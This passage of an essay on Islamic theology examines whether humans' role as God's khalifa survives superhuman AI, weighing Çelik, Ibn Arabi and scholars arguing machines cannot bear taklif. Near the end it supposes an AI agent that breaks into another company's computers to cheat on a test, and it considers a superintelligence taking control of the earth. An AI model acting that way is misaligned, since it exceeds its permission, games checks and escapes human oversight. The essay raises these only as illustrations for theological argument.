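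This answer challenges the superiority a person might feel while cutting down a forest. It does not meet Tlili's objection, though, because it keeps a hierarchy in which only humans can rise, even if they may fail to. A bee cannot rise even by doing exactly what God inspired it to do.

### Servanthood as the content of the role

Lazhar believes that humans are God's deputies but thinks most modern authors misunderstand the role. He sorts their views into six groups and places the majority in one, which reduces the role to settling the earth and using its resources. He objects that God does not use up the earth's resources or profit from its riches, so people who do these things cannot be doing them on God's behalf. He adds that the earth does not need human managers, since it already runs at God's command. He sees vicegerency as the specifically human form of the worship for which God created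 people (51:56). It means preserving the balance that God has established in the soul, society and nature, and restoring it where it has been disturbed.

The objection is strong, and it applies to Abduh and Qutb. It is also a problem for Lazhar, because an earth that does not need managing should not need humans to keep its balance either. He could answer that people are mostly repairing damage they have done themselves, but God announced the khalifa before humans had damaged anything.

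*Epistemic Vicegerency in Islamic Eco-Ethics* (2025), a conference paper, centres on servanthood. It begins with a puzzle in Ibn Arabi's thought about how humans can be both servants, who receive and obey, and vicegerents, who act. The paper's proposed solution draws on Said Nursi (died 1960), whose *Risale-i Nur* ("Epistles of Light") is a multi-volume commentary on the Quran. While Ibn Arabi was interested in how humans become perfect, Nursi wanted them to recognise their *'ajz*, which the paper translates as "neediness" and which can also mean incapacity. On this account, people become God's vicegerents by accepting that they depend on him.

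Such a person "reads" other creatures as signs of God and respects them for what they make known. The paper calls this vicegerency "epistemic" and distinguishes it from a moral vicegerency. On this view, humans have a higher value only as a potential, which they can cultivate but may not claim for themselves. Tlili would probably find this easier to accept than Schmidt and Lala's version, although a potential that only humans have is still a human privilege.

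Nursi started from much the same observation as Abduh. In his *Words*, he remarks that a sparrow or a bee needs about twenty days to acquire the ability to live, which takes a human twenty years. Both men inferred that humans are here to learn, but Abduh thought they are also here to transform the earth, and Nursi that they are also here to ask God for help.

The paper's published proposal is short and sets out its thesis more than it proves it. Another difficulty is that the angels were already serving God, and said so when he announced the khalifa. If the role were only servanthood, it is hard to see why God needed to add humans. One answer, suggested by Nursi's emphasis on need, is that a creature that gets hungry may come to know God as a provider in a way that an angel cannot.

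### When something else manages better

An account of vicegerency is vulnerable to superhuman AI to the extent that it defines the role as competent management, since an AI could manage better than humans. Abduh's account is the most vulnerable. His evidence that humans hold the role was fertile land and new fruit, and a superintelligence might well produce more of both. He could reply that God would still be creating these things by human hands, since humans had built the machine, but this would be less persuasive if the machine had also decided what to grow and why.

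Superhuman AI challenges environmentalists' view of stewardship for a different reason. They judge the khalifa by the condition of the earth, and many of them think humans have done badly. If an AI could set fishing quotas or share out river water with less damage, the people who cared most about stewardship would have the best reason to let it. Sehlawi suggests developing the idea of the khalifa through stories such as that of Joseph, who prepared Egypt for famine after interpreting the king's dream. But in Quran 12:55 Joseph asks to run the storehouses because he is a careful and knowledgeable keeper, and on those grounds he should have stood aside for anyone better at it.

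A superhuman AI would not become khalifa just by managing the world better than humans do. In Mawdudi's analogy, an estate manager keeps his post until the owner dismisses him, even if his neighbour is a more skilful farmer. But if the neighbour did all the farming, it might be hard to say what the manager's post was for. This problem is easier to resolve in al-Sadr's theory, because the community has always had witnesses who know more than it does and who correct it without taking away its right to govern itself. Those witnesses are prophets, Imams and jurists, so a machine would need some other claim to be heard.

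Superhuman AI would hardly threaten Nursi's version of vicegerency, since nobody can depend on God on someone else's behalf. It would partly threaten Lazhar's, since a machine might keep nature, and perhaps much of society, in balance, but people would still have to look after their own souls.

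## Yusuf Çelik's argument of 2023: stewardship will not survive superintelligence

In *Answering Divine Love*, Çelik (2023) argues that stewardship will stop setting humans apart once a superintelligence exists, and that Muslims should look instead at how humans answer God's love. This view is similar to Nursi's emphasis on human need, though Nursi, who died in 1960, did not have superintelligence in mind. Çelik published the article in the philosophy journal *Sophia*, in a special issue on whether the idea of human distinctiveness is "unavoidable or untenable".

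Yusuf Çelik, born in 1986, teaches digital humanities and Islam at VU Amsterdam. He wrote his doctorate on how contemporary Turkish thinkers interpret the Quran. According to Heineken Prizes' *Yusuf Çelik*, he now uses AI to search millions of pages of historical texts for borrowings between religions. His argument about superintelligence is theological and does not depend on when such a machine might arrive.

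No published reply to the article seems to exist, which is not very surprising in so small a field. Firdaus, Ghozali and Alghifary (2025), in *Islamic Philosophy and Artificial Intelligence*, searched for work on the two subjects published from 2014 to 2024. They found 19 publications in English and 12 in Arabic, some of which had little to do with Islamic philosophy. Çelik's argument has therefore been tested far less than al-Razi's views on angels, which scholars examined over several centuries.

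### The angels' question, asked again

Çelik begins with the angels, who could not understand why God would create a harmful creature when he already had flawless worshippers. He takes them to be asking what makes humans special. Humans have since been able to point to various ways they exceed other creatures, but a superintelligence would exceed humans in at least intelligence and power, so the angels' question would need a new answer.

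The two situations are less alike than this suggests. The angels worried about human conduct. They did not claim to know more than Adam, and when God tested them on the names, they admitted they could not answer. A superintelligence would challenge humans on knowledge, where Adam did better than the angels, and it might behave no better than humans. The comparison works best for a machine that is both more intelligent and better behaved than humans. Al-Razi would also have denied that humans exceeded all other creatures before AI, since he ranked angels above them.

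Çelik lists the philosopher Nick Bostrom among the article's keywords. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far better than humans at planning and invention could use that advantage to take control of the world. Çelik's first premise is similar, because he expects the machine to exceed humans in power as well as intelligence. Bostrom also argued that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. If so, a machine would not become loving or merciful simply by becoming more intelligent, which would support Çelik's argument.

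Some Muslim philosophers reject the premise that machines could surpass humans. Firdaus and colleagues report that the Malaysian philosopher Osman Bakar holds that human intelligence will always be superior to AI because humans create AI. He also thinks superintelligence will fail, since the best thing humans can make is still a creature and so cannot surpass the perfect intelligence of the Prophet Muhammad.

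Neither argument is convincing. Programmers have long written chess programs that beat them, so a product can surpass its maker at the task it was made for. In Islamic belief Muhammad was also a created being, so being created does not in itself put a machine below him. Even if no machine could match a prophet's intelligence, it might still far exceed everyone else's. Çelik has a better starting point because he grants that the machine is superior, so his answer does not depend on engineers failing to build it.

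### Two marks that would disappear

In Çelik's account, premodern Sunni exegetes distinguished humans from angels by two things, stewardship and what he calls "reproductive knowledge". The second phrase probably means knowledge that someone learns and then reproduces, as Adam did when he told the angels the names God had taught him. It could also mean knowledge that people pass on to one another. In either case, a computer would be a serious rival to humans, since people build computers to store information and give it back.

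The exegete al-Baydawi, for example, relied on both marks. He concluded from the naming scene that knowledge is better than worship and is a condition of khilafa, indeed its main support. Al-Razi also wrote in his commentary on the Quran that God showed his wisdom in creating Adam by revealing Adam's knowledge. The Fountain's *Taught Adam the Names* gives a modern version from Nursi, in which stewards carry out God's commands and enforce his laws on earth. They need knowledge to do this, so God taught Adam the names. Superintelligence challenges this part of Nursi's thought more than his emphasis on human need.

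If stewardship rests on knowledge, the two marks are likely to fail together, because a machine that knew more than humans would also seem the better steward. Çelik calls both marks brittle, which seems fair for al-Baydawi's version.

But not every exegete explained God's answer to the angels this way. Ibn Kathir explained that God would raise prophets, martyrs and other righteous people among Adam's children, and Hussain thinks God made the same point by showing Adam his descendants. A superintelligence would not make a martyr any less brave, so Muslims who accept this answer could agree with Çelik about the two marks and still not need a new account of what makes humans special.

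Çelik's claim that the marks will "disappear" could also mean either that humans will lose them or that they will no longer be unique to humans. If a machine knew as much as humans do, knowledge would stop distinguishing them, but they would still know what they knew before. Humans could likewise remain stewards alongside a machine, just as a lifeguard keeps the job when a second one is hired. To show that humans would lose their stewardship, Çelik would need to argue that the machine would replace them as stewards, not merely join them.

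### Whether a better steward replaces the old one

That further argument would be difficult to make if stewardship is an office, because doing a job better than the person appointed to it does not transfer the appointment. The order of events in sura 2 also counts against it. God announces the khalifa in 2:30 and teaches Adam the names in 2:31, so Adam did not win the position by knowing them. A defender of al-Baydawi could reply that God appointed Adam in view of what he was going to teach him. Even so, God gave Adam the knowledge the office required, rather than choosing him because he already knew the most.

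Someone can also qualify for an office without being the best candidate, as most Sunni jurists recognised in the case of caliphs. If al-Baydawi is right that khilafa requires knowledge, humans would lose it by becoming too ignorant for the task, but not merely because a machine knew more.

Çelik has a good answer to this objection, however, because he is asking a different question. He wants to know what makes humans special, and an appointment does not explain that. When God announced the appointment, the angels asked why he would make it. Replying that humans are special because God appointed them only repeats the announcement. God answered only that he knew what the angels did not, and for a Muslim who is content with that reply, the appointment may be enough. Çelik is looking for a reason that humans can understand and that would still hold if a superintelligence existed.

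His argument is therefore stronger against stewardship as an explanation of human worth than against stewardship as a duty. A superintelligence could make it absurd to say that God values humans for their skill at managing fisheries, but God could still expect humans to look after the fish.

### To be known and loved

Çelik finds his alternative in Ibn Arabi. His followers call him *al-shaykh al-akbar*, "the greatest master", so scholars call the tradition that grew up around his work "Akbarian". Two sayings matter most for understanding the ideas Çelik uses. In one, which Sufis often quote, God says he was a hidden treasure and loved to be known, so he created the world. In the other, Muhammad says that God created Adam in his image.

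The first saying explains why creation involves love. God needs nothing, but he loves to be known, and creatures can respond by recognising him. Ibn Arabi admitted the saying had no reliable chain of transmitters, but believed he had confirmed it by mystical insight. The second saying is in the most respected Sunni collections of hadith, though Muslims disagree about what it means. Some early scholars tried to avoid giving God an image by taking "his" to refer to someone other than God. Ibn Arabi took it to refer to God, and understood the image in terms of God's names.

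In the first chapter of *The Bezels of Wisdom*, Ibn Arabi says that God wished to see his names in a single being that contained them all. The world without Adam was like an unpolished mirror, and Adam was its polish. The angels displayed only some of the names and did not realise that there were others. Ibn Arabi adds that the angels, in disputing with God, were doing the kind of thing they expected of Adam. In a later chapter, he writes that the human was made in two images, God's and the world's. Firdaus and colleagues quote this passage and ask where it leaves AI, whose makers are human, but do not try to answer.

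Çelik uses these ideas to argue that humans are distinctive in their capacity to respond expansively to God's love of being recognised. In his account, people respond by imitating divine virtues that work in "counterintuitive and illogical ways" and by showing fragility and lack instead of claiming to be exceptional.

God's mercy in the Quran is an example of a virtue that looks illogical. In 6:160, God rewards a good deed tenfold but repays a bad one only with its equal, whereas strict accounting would treat both the same way. Humans can imitate this generosity. In 59:9, God praises the people of Medina for putting newcomers before themselves even when they were poor. Someone trying only to use resources efficiently might have told them to feed their own families first.

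The second part of the response, showing fragility and lack, nearly reverses Abduh's view of the human role. Abduh also began with human weakness, but he treated it as the starting point for unlimited learning and power, whereas Çelik makes lack part of what humans have to offer God. A rich person who gives away a meal gives up little, while a hungry person who does the same has to trust that God will provide.

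Çelik also says that superintelligence already responds in part to God's love. Ibn Arabi thought that things other than conscious worshippers could respond to it. Doko (2026), in *From Combination to Individuation*, explains that in this tradition nothing in the cosmos is simply dead matter. All things praise God in their own way, and each displays some of his names. A stone responds by being what God made it, and a computer presumably does too. Çelik argues that a superintelligence would have to respond more as humans do before it could answer divine love as well as they can.

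### Can a machine be merciful?

The virtues Çelik relies on may be easier for a machine to copy than he suggests. Today's AI systems learn largely from human writing, which includes a great deal about mercy, and they can already recommend forgiving someone who does not deserve it.

Even a machine that only calculated might forgive. In 1992 the biologist Martin Nowak and the mathematician Karl Sigmund simulated players who met repeatedly and could cooperate or cheat. The players sometimes made mistakes, so those who punished every offence could get stuck in long rounds of retaliation. Over time, a more generous strategy that let about a third of offences go did better. Forgiveness can therefore be sensible over many encounters even when it looks irrational in a single one. A superintelligence with very long plans might find much of what humans call selfless behaviour useful.

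Çelik could reply that this is not the same virtue. The generous strategy includes forgiveness because it is advantageous, whereas a believer is supposed to forgive out of love for a God who forgives. This distinction is reasonable, and Muslims often judge actions by their intentions. But it distinguishes humans by their motives instead of their conduct, and motives are much harder to observe. A person and a machine could treat the same offender in the same way, and perhaps only God would know whether the machine had acted out of love.

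It would also matter whether the machine had a mind that could love God. Doko argues that Ibn Arabi's view of the world leaves this open. He also draws on Mulla Sadra (died 1640), a Persian philosopher who held that existence comes in degrees and is closely tied to awareness. Both give him reason to think that being made by people does not by itself prevent a machine from having a mind. Its parts would have to form a sufficiently unified centre of awareness, which might happen in a future machine that was integrated and receptive, distinguished itself from the world, and remained the same subject over time. Doko thinks current language models probably lack such a centre.

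Doko says that neither Ibn Arabi nor Mulla Sadra wrote about AI, and that he is developing their ideas further. He argues only that artificial minds are possible. He does not show that one would love God or be under taklif, on which many scholars base their case against machines. But his argument makes it difficult to use Ibn Arabi to draw a permanent line between humans and machines, because if the whole cosmos is alive, it is hard to explain why silicon would not be.

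### Is fragility safer than power?

Fragility seems a safer mark than intelligence, since nobody is trying to build a machine that gets ill and dies. Some Christian writers have also turned to human weakness in response to AI. *Sustaining Human Vulnerability at the Crossroads of the Sciences of the Self*, for example, addresses fears that AI threatens the self by drawing on an older Christian view of the embodied psyche, which includes both vulnerability and spiritual intelligence.

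But fragility alone does not distinguish humans from animals or machines. A sparrow is more fragile than a person, and machines need electricity, wear out and can be turned off. In Islamic belief a superintelligence, however powerful, would also depend on God for its existence at every moment, just as humans do.

Çelik writes of *exhibiting* fragility, which may help his argument here. A sparrow is weak but, as far as anyone knows, does not reflect on its weakness or turn it into a prayer. Humans would differ in that they know they are needy and can bring that need to God. A machine might know its own limits better than people know theirs, but unless it also feared or wanted something, its knowledge might be closer to a description of those limits than to a prayer.

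Human fragility might not last either. A superintelligence could cure diseases, prevent famines and perhaps slow ageing, and people with safe, comfortable lives would show less weakness. They would still need God according to Quran 35:15, which says that people are the poor and God needs nothing, but they might stop noticing that need. Quran 96:6–7 warns that human beings go too far once they see themselves as self-sufficient. If a felt need for God is what distinguishes humans, a superintelligence could weaken that feeling even if it lacked the feeling itself.

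Çelik says that a superintelligence must make progress *before* it can answer as humans do, which suggests that humans may not always be alone in giving a full response. If so, his proposed mark would have the same problem as knowledge and stewardship, because a machine could eventually share it.

Still, the best reason to prefer Çelik's answer may be that a machine can displace a human steward but not a human who loves God. If a machine decides how much water each farm receives, a human cannot make the same decision, so the machine's success leaves the human with less to do. A machine that learned to love God would take nothing from a person who already did, because a second worshipper does not use up any of God's mercy. Love of God might then stop being unique to humans, but it would not lose its value.

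### The office returns

Ibn Arabi ties the image of God to khilafa. In the same chapter on Adam, he argues that Adam is khalifa because he brings together the image of God and the image of the world. On this account, a deputy must reflect the one who appointed him and have what the people in his care need. Replacing stewardship with Ibn Arabi's view therefore means adopting another account of the khalifa.

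This is awkward for Çelik, because a machine that came to reflect God's names as fully as humans can would seem to meet Ibn Arabi's condition for vicegerency. The challenge to humans would then come from a machine that loved better than they do, rather than one that knew more, as in al-Baydawi's version. That is much less alarming, since most people who fear superintelligence would be relieved to learn that it was merciful, generous and aware of its dependence on God.

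Ibn Arabi also did not think that every human fulfilled the role. He distinguished the perfect human, who truly reflects God's names, from the "animal human", who has a human shape but lives like other animals. The distinctive human trait is therefore a potential that many people never realise. It would be unfair to compare the best possible human with an ordinary machine, or a saintly machine with a thug. Çelik's reference to a human "capacity" allows for unrealised potential, but it means that a particular person might answer God's love less well than a particular machine.

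### Muslims who reject Ibn Arabi

Many Muslims distrust Ibn Arabi, which limits how far an answer based on his thought can spread. Ibn Taymiyya accused him of erasing the difference between God and creation. In the fifteenth century al-Biqa'i, a Syrian exegete, wrote a book declaring him an unbeliever. The Egyptian scholar al-Suyuti (died 1505) replied that Ibn Arabi was a saint, but said people should not read his books. Others honoured him more openly, including the Ottoman sultan Selim I, who built a tomb and mosque for him in Damascus. His critics have had many followers since, especially among Salafis, who try to base their beliefs on those of the first Muslim generations.

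Critics could start by rejecting the saying about the hidden treasure. Ibn Taymiyya said that he knew of no chain of transmission for it, strong or weak, and that it did not come from Muhammad. A Muslim who accepts only well-attested hadith will not take a claim of mystical insight as a substitute for a reliable chain. If Çelik's case rested entirely on this saying, it would not persuade such a reader.

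Much of his conclusion could stand without it, though. The Quran says in 5:54 that God will bring a people whom he loves and who love him. Ibn Taymiyya defined worship as the greatest love combined with the greatest humility, which is close to Çelik's pairing of love and lack. Ibn Taymiyya, a critic of Ibn Arabi, and Çelik, an admirer, therefore largely agree on how people should respond to God, even though they have very different views of what the world is.

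A hadith in the collection of Muslim ibn al-Hajjaj (died 875), one of the two that Sunnis trust most, supports the case for human fragility even better. In it, Muhammad tells his companions that if they did not sin, God would remove them and bring people who would sin and ask his forgiveness, and he would forgive them. Muslims take this to mean that God loves to forgive, which requires someone who needs forgiveness. They do not read it as encouragement to sin. The hadith also reverses the usual worry about replacement, because God would replace flawless creatures with flawed ones. On this account, a machine that never did wrong would have no obvious advantage over humans, just as the angels, who obey God perfectly, had none.

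Ibn Taymiyya's pupil Ibn al-Qayyim (died 1350) argued that God's names, such as "the Forgiving" and "the Pardoning", require effects in the world, so God's wisdom allowed for creatures who would sin and repent. This resembles Ibn Arabi's view that God wished to see his names displayed, but it does not depend on the hidden treasure or the claim that Adam contains all the names. Ibn al-Qayyim was less comfortable with talk of imitating God's qualities and preferred to speak of calling on God by his names, as Quran 7:180 commands.

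A Muslim who took this route would have a weaker claim about human uniqueness, because jinn can also sin, repent and love God, and Ibn Taymiyya's definition of worship applies to them as much as to humans. Ibn Arabi's idea that only humans can display all of God's names gave Çelik a reason to rank the human response above that of other creatures. Without it, someone could still explain to the angels why God would want creatures who fail and ask for mercy, but not why those creatures had to be human.

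## Why many scholars say a machine cannot hold the office

Çelik granted that a superintelligence could outdo humans in knowledge and stewardship, and looked for something else that would set humans apart. Most of the Muslim scholars who wrote about AI and the khilafa in 2025 and 2026 saw no need for this. They argued that a machine cannot be khalifa, however capable, because it cannot be under taklif.

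These scholars argue that God gave the khalifa a commission, and that whoever holds it must answer to God for how they carry it out. Only a mukallaf can do that, because it takes reason to understand God's commands and free will to obey or disobey them. Most of these scholars add a spirit (*ruh*), which only God can give. A machine, they say, has none of these. They conclude that it belongs with iron, rivers and the wind among the things God has made to serve humans, and that further progress in AI will not change this.

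The argument is attractive because it does not require humans to be more capable than machines, just as a citizen does not have to be wiser than a foreigner to vote. But only a few scholars have written on the subject, some in short articles for university journals, so their agreement is not strong evidence that they are right.

### The argument in Iraq and Malaysia

Hind Khalaf makes this argument most directly in *Philosophy and Technology between the Human Mind and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the University of Diyala in Iraq. She describes the khilafa as a charge that rests on awareness, will and the ability to tell right from wrong, rather than mere power over the world. In her view, a machine does not choose, because its programmers have already chosen for it. Nobody can therefore hold it accountable, and it cannot share the khilafa with humans or replace them in it.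 She also argues that humans cannot transfer or delegate God's charge to something without a spirit.

Khalaf also draws on the Western philosophers John Searle and David Chalmers. In 1980 Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese answering Chinese questions by following a rule book. The answers look fluent, but the person understands none of them, and Searle thought that a computer was in the same position. Khalaf also cites Chalmers's "hard problem" of explaining why brain activity comes with any experience at all, which she takes to support her view that machines cannot be conscious. This is weaker support, because in the book she cites, *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers argued that a computer with the right organisation would be conscious.

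In *Human and Machine*, Al-Abbasi Al-Hashemi (2026) of the University of Mosul distinguishes creating from making. God creates from nothing, while people only rearrange what he has created. She also argues that responsibility (taklif) depends on reason and free will, and that a machine has no independent reason and no free will because it carries out orders within the limits of its programming. God rewards people for their intentions as well as their deeds, but a machine receives neither reward nor punishment. If it causes harm, the people who made or used it are at fault.

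Her starting point gives little support to her conclusion. Humans cannot create from nothing either, as she says, so the distinction separates God from all his creatures and puts humans and machines in the same category. Her argument that human dignity does not depend on output is more persuasive. A person who loses a job to a machine, or becomes too ill to work, is still a mukallaf with a commission from God. Abduh would have found this harder to explain, because he thought fertile land and new fruit showed that humans held the role.

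Al-Hashemi's quotations from classical authors need checking before anyone relies on them. She credits the theologian al-Juwayni (died 1085) with saying that a machine cannot be aware of itself because human programming governs it. He cannot have written that, and she cites the same volume and page number for it as for a modern Arabic dictionary.

In Malaysia, Wan Ismail and Berghout's *Al-Istikhlāf Framework in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) starts from the idea that each person is both God's servant and his khalifa. It bases human identity on the intellect, the heart, the soul, the self and the *fitra*, the disposition with which God creates every person. Wan Ismail and Berghout hold that algorithms cannot replicate the moral and spiritual side of human beings, and they use the doctrine of istikhlaf to assess how AI affects work, mental health, relationships and worship. Their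 list of human attributes is longer than Khalaf's, which makes it harder for a machine to qualify. It is also harder to tell which attribute matters most and how to judge a machine that had some of them.

### Being conscious and being answerable

The claim that a machine feels nothing is different from the claim that it is not answerable to God, though scholars who make this argument often treat them as the same. A cat is conscious but has no religious duties. In a well-known hadith, Muhammad says that the pen which records people's deeds does not write against a sleeper until he wakes, a child until he grows up or an insane person until he recovers his reason, yet all of these people have a spirit. A machine that felt pain and joy would therefore not necessarily be responsible to God for anything.

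It is less clear whether a creature could be answerable without being conscious. Most Muslims would probably say it could not, because reward and punishment would be pointless for something that could not experience them. If they are right, proving that machines have no experience would be enough to exclude them from taklif, but nobody has proved this because there is no agreed test for experience in other beings.

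Al-Hashemi connects consciousness with the spirit that God breathed into Adam, and says that no technology can imitate it. But the Quran does not describe God breathing his spirit into the jinn, and they are still under taklif. Muslims generally believe that jinn have souls of some kind, so she could reply that God gave them theirs in another way. That would mean a creature can become answerable without the breath that Adam received.

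The Quran also discourages confident claims about the spirit. In 17:85, God tells Muhammad to answer questions about it by saying that it is a matter for his Lord and that people have received only a little knowledge. Al-Hashemi could use this verse against engineers who promise to build a machine with a spirit, but it also gives theologians reason to hesitate before declaring that God will never place one in a machine.

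### What the theologians required

*Kalām, Humans and AI* (Guessoum 2026) is a more careful attempt to apply kalam. It relies mainly on Abd al-Jabbar (died 1025), a leading Mu'tazili, who defined the mukallaf as capable, knowing, aware, living and willing. He reasoned that God imposes an act only on someone who is able to do it, knows how and can make it happen in one way and not another. He added that nobody can be capable without being alive.

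The Mu'tazilis insisted on such conditions because they believed that God is just. If he punished people for acts that he had produced in them, he would be unjust, so people must originate their own acts. Abd al-Jabbar found evidence for this in the fact that people praise a benefactor and blame a wrongdoer but do not blame anyone for being ugly.

Guessoum concludes that current AI lacks intention, soul, spirit, and reason in the moral and spiritual sense. Intention matters because, according to a famous hadith, God judges actions by what people intended. Someone who drops a coin by accident has not given alms, even if a beggar picks it up. Likewise, a program that transfers money to a charity has not been generous unless it meant to be.

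However, Guessoum allows AI *ihdath*, or "origination", which means making new things from existing material, while only God creates. This is a significant concession, since the Mu'tazilis held people responsible for their acts because they originate them. Guessoum could reply that the Mu'tazilis had in mind a being that knows and intends what it does, and elsewhere in the paper he doubts that AI originates things as humans do. But then a lack of knowledge and intention is enough to exclude the machine, and its lack of a soul and spirit, which Abd al-Jabbar's definition does not mention, adds little to the argument.

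Life may be the condition that a machine most obviously fails. Abd al-Jabbar required it because he thought only a living being could have the power to act, but software that can book a flight or move money has that power in at least the everyday sense. A modern follower of his would need to explain what being alive adds.

Guessoum, who uses kalam most carefully of these scholars, limits his conclusion to AI as it has developed so far, and so offers the least assurance about a superintelligence. He says that the question of agency will look very different for artificial general intelligence, a possible AI that could learn any intellectual task, and even asks whether someone could program a machine to be oriented towards God. Khalaf and Al-Hashemi, by contrast, think that no amount of progress would change the answer.

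The argument would be different for the Ash'aris, who held that God creates every human act and that people only "acquire" it. Al-Amidi (died 1233), whom Guessoum quotes, wrote that the power God creates in humans has no real effect on what they do. If so, a machine can't be ruled out because something else determines its behaviour, since the same is true of humans. One of Al-Hashemi's stated aims is to show what the Ash'ari method can do, but her claim that machines only carry out their programming would fit better in a Mu'tazili argument.

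An Ash'ari has a simpler reason to exclude machines. Taklif depends on God addressing commands to a creature, and in the Quran he addresses humans and jinn. No revelation places machines under his law. This reason would exclude even a machine with perfect reason and a will of its own, because engineers cannot make God address it. God could still choose to address a machine. Many Ash'aris thought he could even impose duties beyond a creature's ability, so they could hardly say that a machine's limitations would prevent him.

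The schools would therefore disagree about a future machine that really knew, willed and understood what it was doing. Abd al-Jabbar thought that reason obliges people to know God before any revelation reaches them. If he also counted the machine as living, he would have to conclude that it already had duties. An Ash'ari would say it had none until God imposed them.

### The heart and the self

Abdelnour, who works at the Oxford Centre for Muslim-Christian Studies and al-Azhar in Cairo, thinks Muslim discussions of AI have concentrated too much on the mind (*Artificial Intelligence and the Islamic Theology of Technology*, 2025). He points out that the Quran attributes understanding to the heart (*qalb*) and says that revelation came down upon Muhammad's heart (26:194). He takes the heart to be the centre of thought, morality and spiritual life. He believes a machine can never truly understand,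 even if it reasons better than humans, because it has no heart in this sense.

He applies this to the question of whether a machine could lead the daily prayers. A prayer leader must intend to worship God, be conscious of him and feel humble before him, so a machine that recited the Quran perfectly would still not qualify. The same reasoning would exclude it from the khilafa. Abdelnour, though, mainly uses the doctrine of khilafa to remind people that they are responsible for the technology they build.

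This argument does not weaken as AI reasons better, unlike arguments based on the mistakes of today's AI. But Abdelnour does not explain how anyone could tell whether a being has a heart in his sense. One of the verses he cites, 7:179, describes jinn as well as humans, so the heart need not be a human organ. The verse also says that many jinn and humans have hearts with which they do not understand and are bound for hell, so a creature can evidently fail to understand with its heart and still be under taklif.

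In *Immortality through AI?*, Faruque (2026) gives a reason why a machine might never have an inner life. He is responding to Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who predicts that AI will match human intelligence by 2029 and that humans will merge with machines by about 2045. Kurzweil regards a person as a pattern of information that a computer could in principle copy. He expects future machines to pray, meditate and claim to be conscious, and he expects people to believe them.

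Faruque objects that awareness is not a pattern. People know a tree by forming a representation of it, and computers can store representations, but people know that they exist without representing themselves. Faruque relies here on Islamic philosophers who hold that the self is present to itself before it has any particular thought. If these philosophers are right, a machine could process symbols forever without becoming aware.

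One of Kurzweil's own thought experiments gives Faruque some support. Kurzweil imagines a digital copy of a living person's brain, with all the same memories, and concedes that the copy would be someone else, since the original would still be there. This suggests that information alone does not determine who someone is. It does not show that the copy would be unconscious, however, and Kurzweil thinks it would be conscious.

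Doko, who drew on some of the same philosophy, left open the possibility that a machine could have a mind. The disagreement is partly about whether a machine can ever do more than process symbols. A machine's behaviour may not settle this, because being aware of oneself does not make that awareness visible to others. Kurzweil also accepts that no objective test for consciousness exists.

Even if Faruque is right, he has shown only that machines are not conscious. He also notes that Islamic law has different terms for different aspects of a person, including *dhimma*, which refers to a person as the bearer of obligations. An infant who inherits a house can owe money on it long before becoming a mukallaf. A government could similarly let a machine own property or owe damages, as governments already let companies do, without making it answerable to God.

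Bulgen (2025), a theologian at Marmara University in Istanbul, agrees in *Yapay Zeka’nın Neresindeyiz?* ("Where Are We with AI?") that current AI is not conscious. He says a language model completes "Ankara is Turkey's..." with "capital" because that word is probable there, not because the model has any concept of a capital. But he adds that if God placed humans under taklif because of their reason, consciousness and free will, and algorithms can simulate these, it becomes harder to say what humans' special position rests on.

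The obvious reply is that simulating something is not the same as having it, just as a pilot in a flight simulator does not go anywhere. But Bulgen raises a case that is harder to answer. Researchers can use AI to roughly reconstruct the picture someone is looking at from a brain scan. If machines could also predict or steer people's choices, they might cast doubt on human free will without having any themselves.

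Most Muslim theologians believe that God knows every choice in advance and still holds people responsible, so a machine's forecast would not excuse anyone. Steering people's choices is a more serious problem, because Islamic law sometimes excuses people when others force them to act. According to 16:106, a believer who denies the faith under compulsion, but whose heart remains at peace in the faith, does not incur God's anger. A machine that quietly shaped what people wanted would be harder to recognise as compulsion than an armed threat.

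### Does a machine only do what it is told?

Some versions of the argument also depend on testable claims about how AI behaves. In a June 2026 article, Al-Hashemi writes that AI has no will and cannot produce itself. She considers the opposite view closer to science fiction than to reality.

Khalaf's claim that programming makes a machine's choices for it fits older software better than current AI, because much of current AI's behaviour was not decided by its programmers. Guessoum explains that early systems followed rules that programmers had written out, whereas most recent ones learn statistical patterns from data. He also cites research suggesting that larger models can develop abilities that nobody explicitly programmed. He still denies that AI systems have intentions of their own.

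Such a system might also do things its makers never wanted. Suppose a company asked an AI agent, a system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, to get the best possible score on a test. The agent might break into another company's computers to look for the answers, although nobody told it to.

This would not show that the agent had a spirit or was under taklif. A horse that throws its rider and jumps a fence has disobeyed its owner, but nobody thinks it has sinned. To disobey God, a creature must know that he has commanded something, or at least that what it is doing is wrong. An agent can exceed its instructions while pursuing a goal without knowing either.

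Even a single break-in of this kind, done without permission, would still refute the claim that a machine only does what it is told, if that means an AI does only what its makers and users want. If the claim means that everything an AI does results from its code, its training and its surroundings, it may well be true, but then it does not distinguish machines from horses, or from humans as the Ash'aris understood them.

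The claim that AI cannot produce itself matters less. Guessoum says that language models can write computer code, so a model could at least help people build its successor, though that is still far from producing itself unaided.

Al-Hashemi could add, correctly, that even a machine that built its own successor would be making and not creating, but her argument does not need this point. Humans do not produce themselves either, and Abd al-Jabbar did not list self-production among the conditions of taklif.

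She cannot give up the claim about will so easily, because her argument depends on it. She could define will more narrowly, as the ability to choose between obeying and disobeying God for reasons one understands. The agent that cheated on its test would not have needed that ability to cheat. But confirming that a more advanced machine lacked it would be very difficult, especially if the machine said it believed in God. The Ash'ari reason is safer, because nothing a machine does or says can place it under God's commands.

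### Control without a commission

Even if machines can never be under taklif, and so can never hold the office, they could still hold power over humans. A machine does not need a spirit to run a power station or shut one down. If a superintelligence took control of the earth, Khalaf would be right that it was not the khalifa, but humans would still have to live with its decisions.

The argument may make rule by machines look more dangerous. A human tyrant will have to answer to God and might hold back out of fear of judgement. If a machine is not under taklif, it faces neither judgement nor reward. People might still build it to behave well, but they could not rely on conscience to restrain it. The argument therefore gives Muslims who accept it a strong reason not to let machines rule, but it does not show that machines never will.

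Al-Hashemi and Khalaf argue that a machine cannot hold the office, but they still want rules on AI. Al-Hashemi wants binding laws, and thinks that people should keep decisions of great consequence and moral responsibility for themselves. Khalaf warns against "machine-centrism", in which people hand essential tasks to machines at the expense of their own role. She asks for religious and ethical rules on the use of AI in sensitive areas such as courts, medicine and education.

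Khalaf also calls the replacement of humans in essential decisions a direct threat to the khilafa, although she says that nobody can transfer it to a machine. She probably means that people could stop doing what God asked of them while still holding the commission. Similarly, a night guard who sleeps through his shift still has the job, which is why his employer can blame him for neglecting it.

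## Could humans give the trust away?

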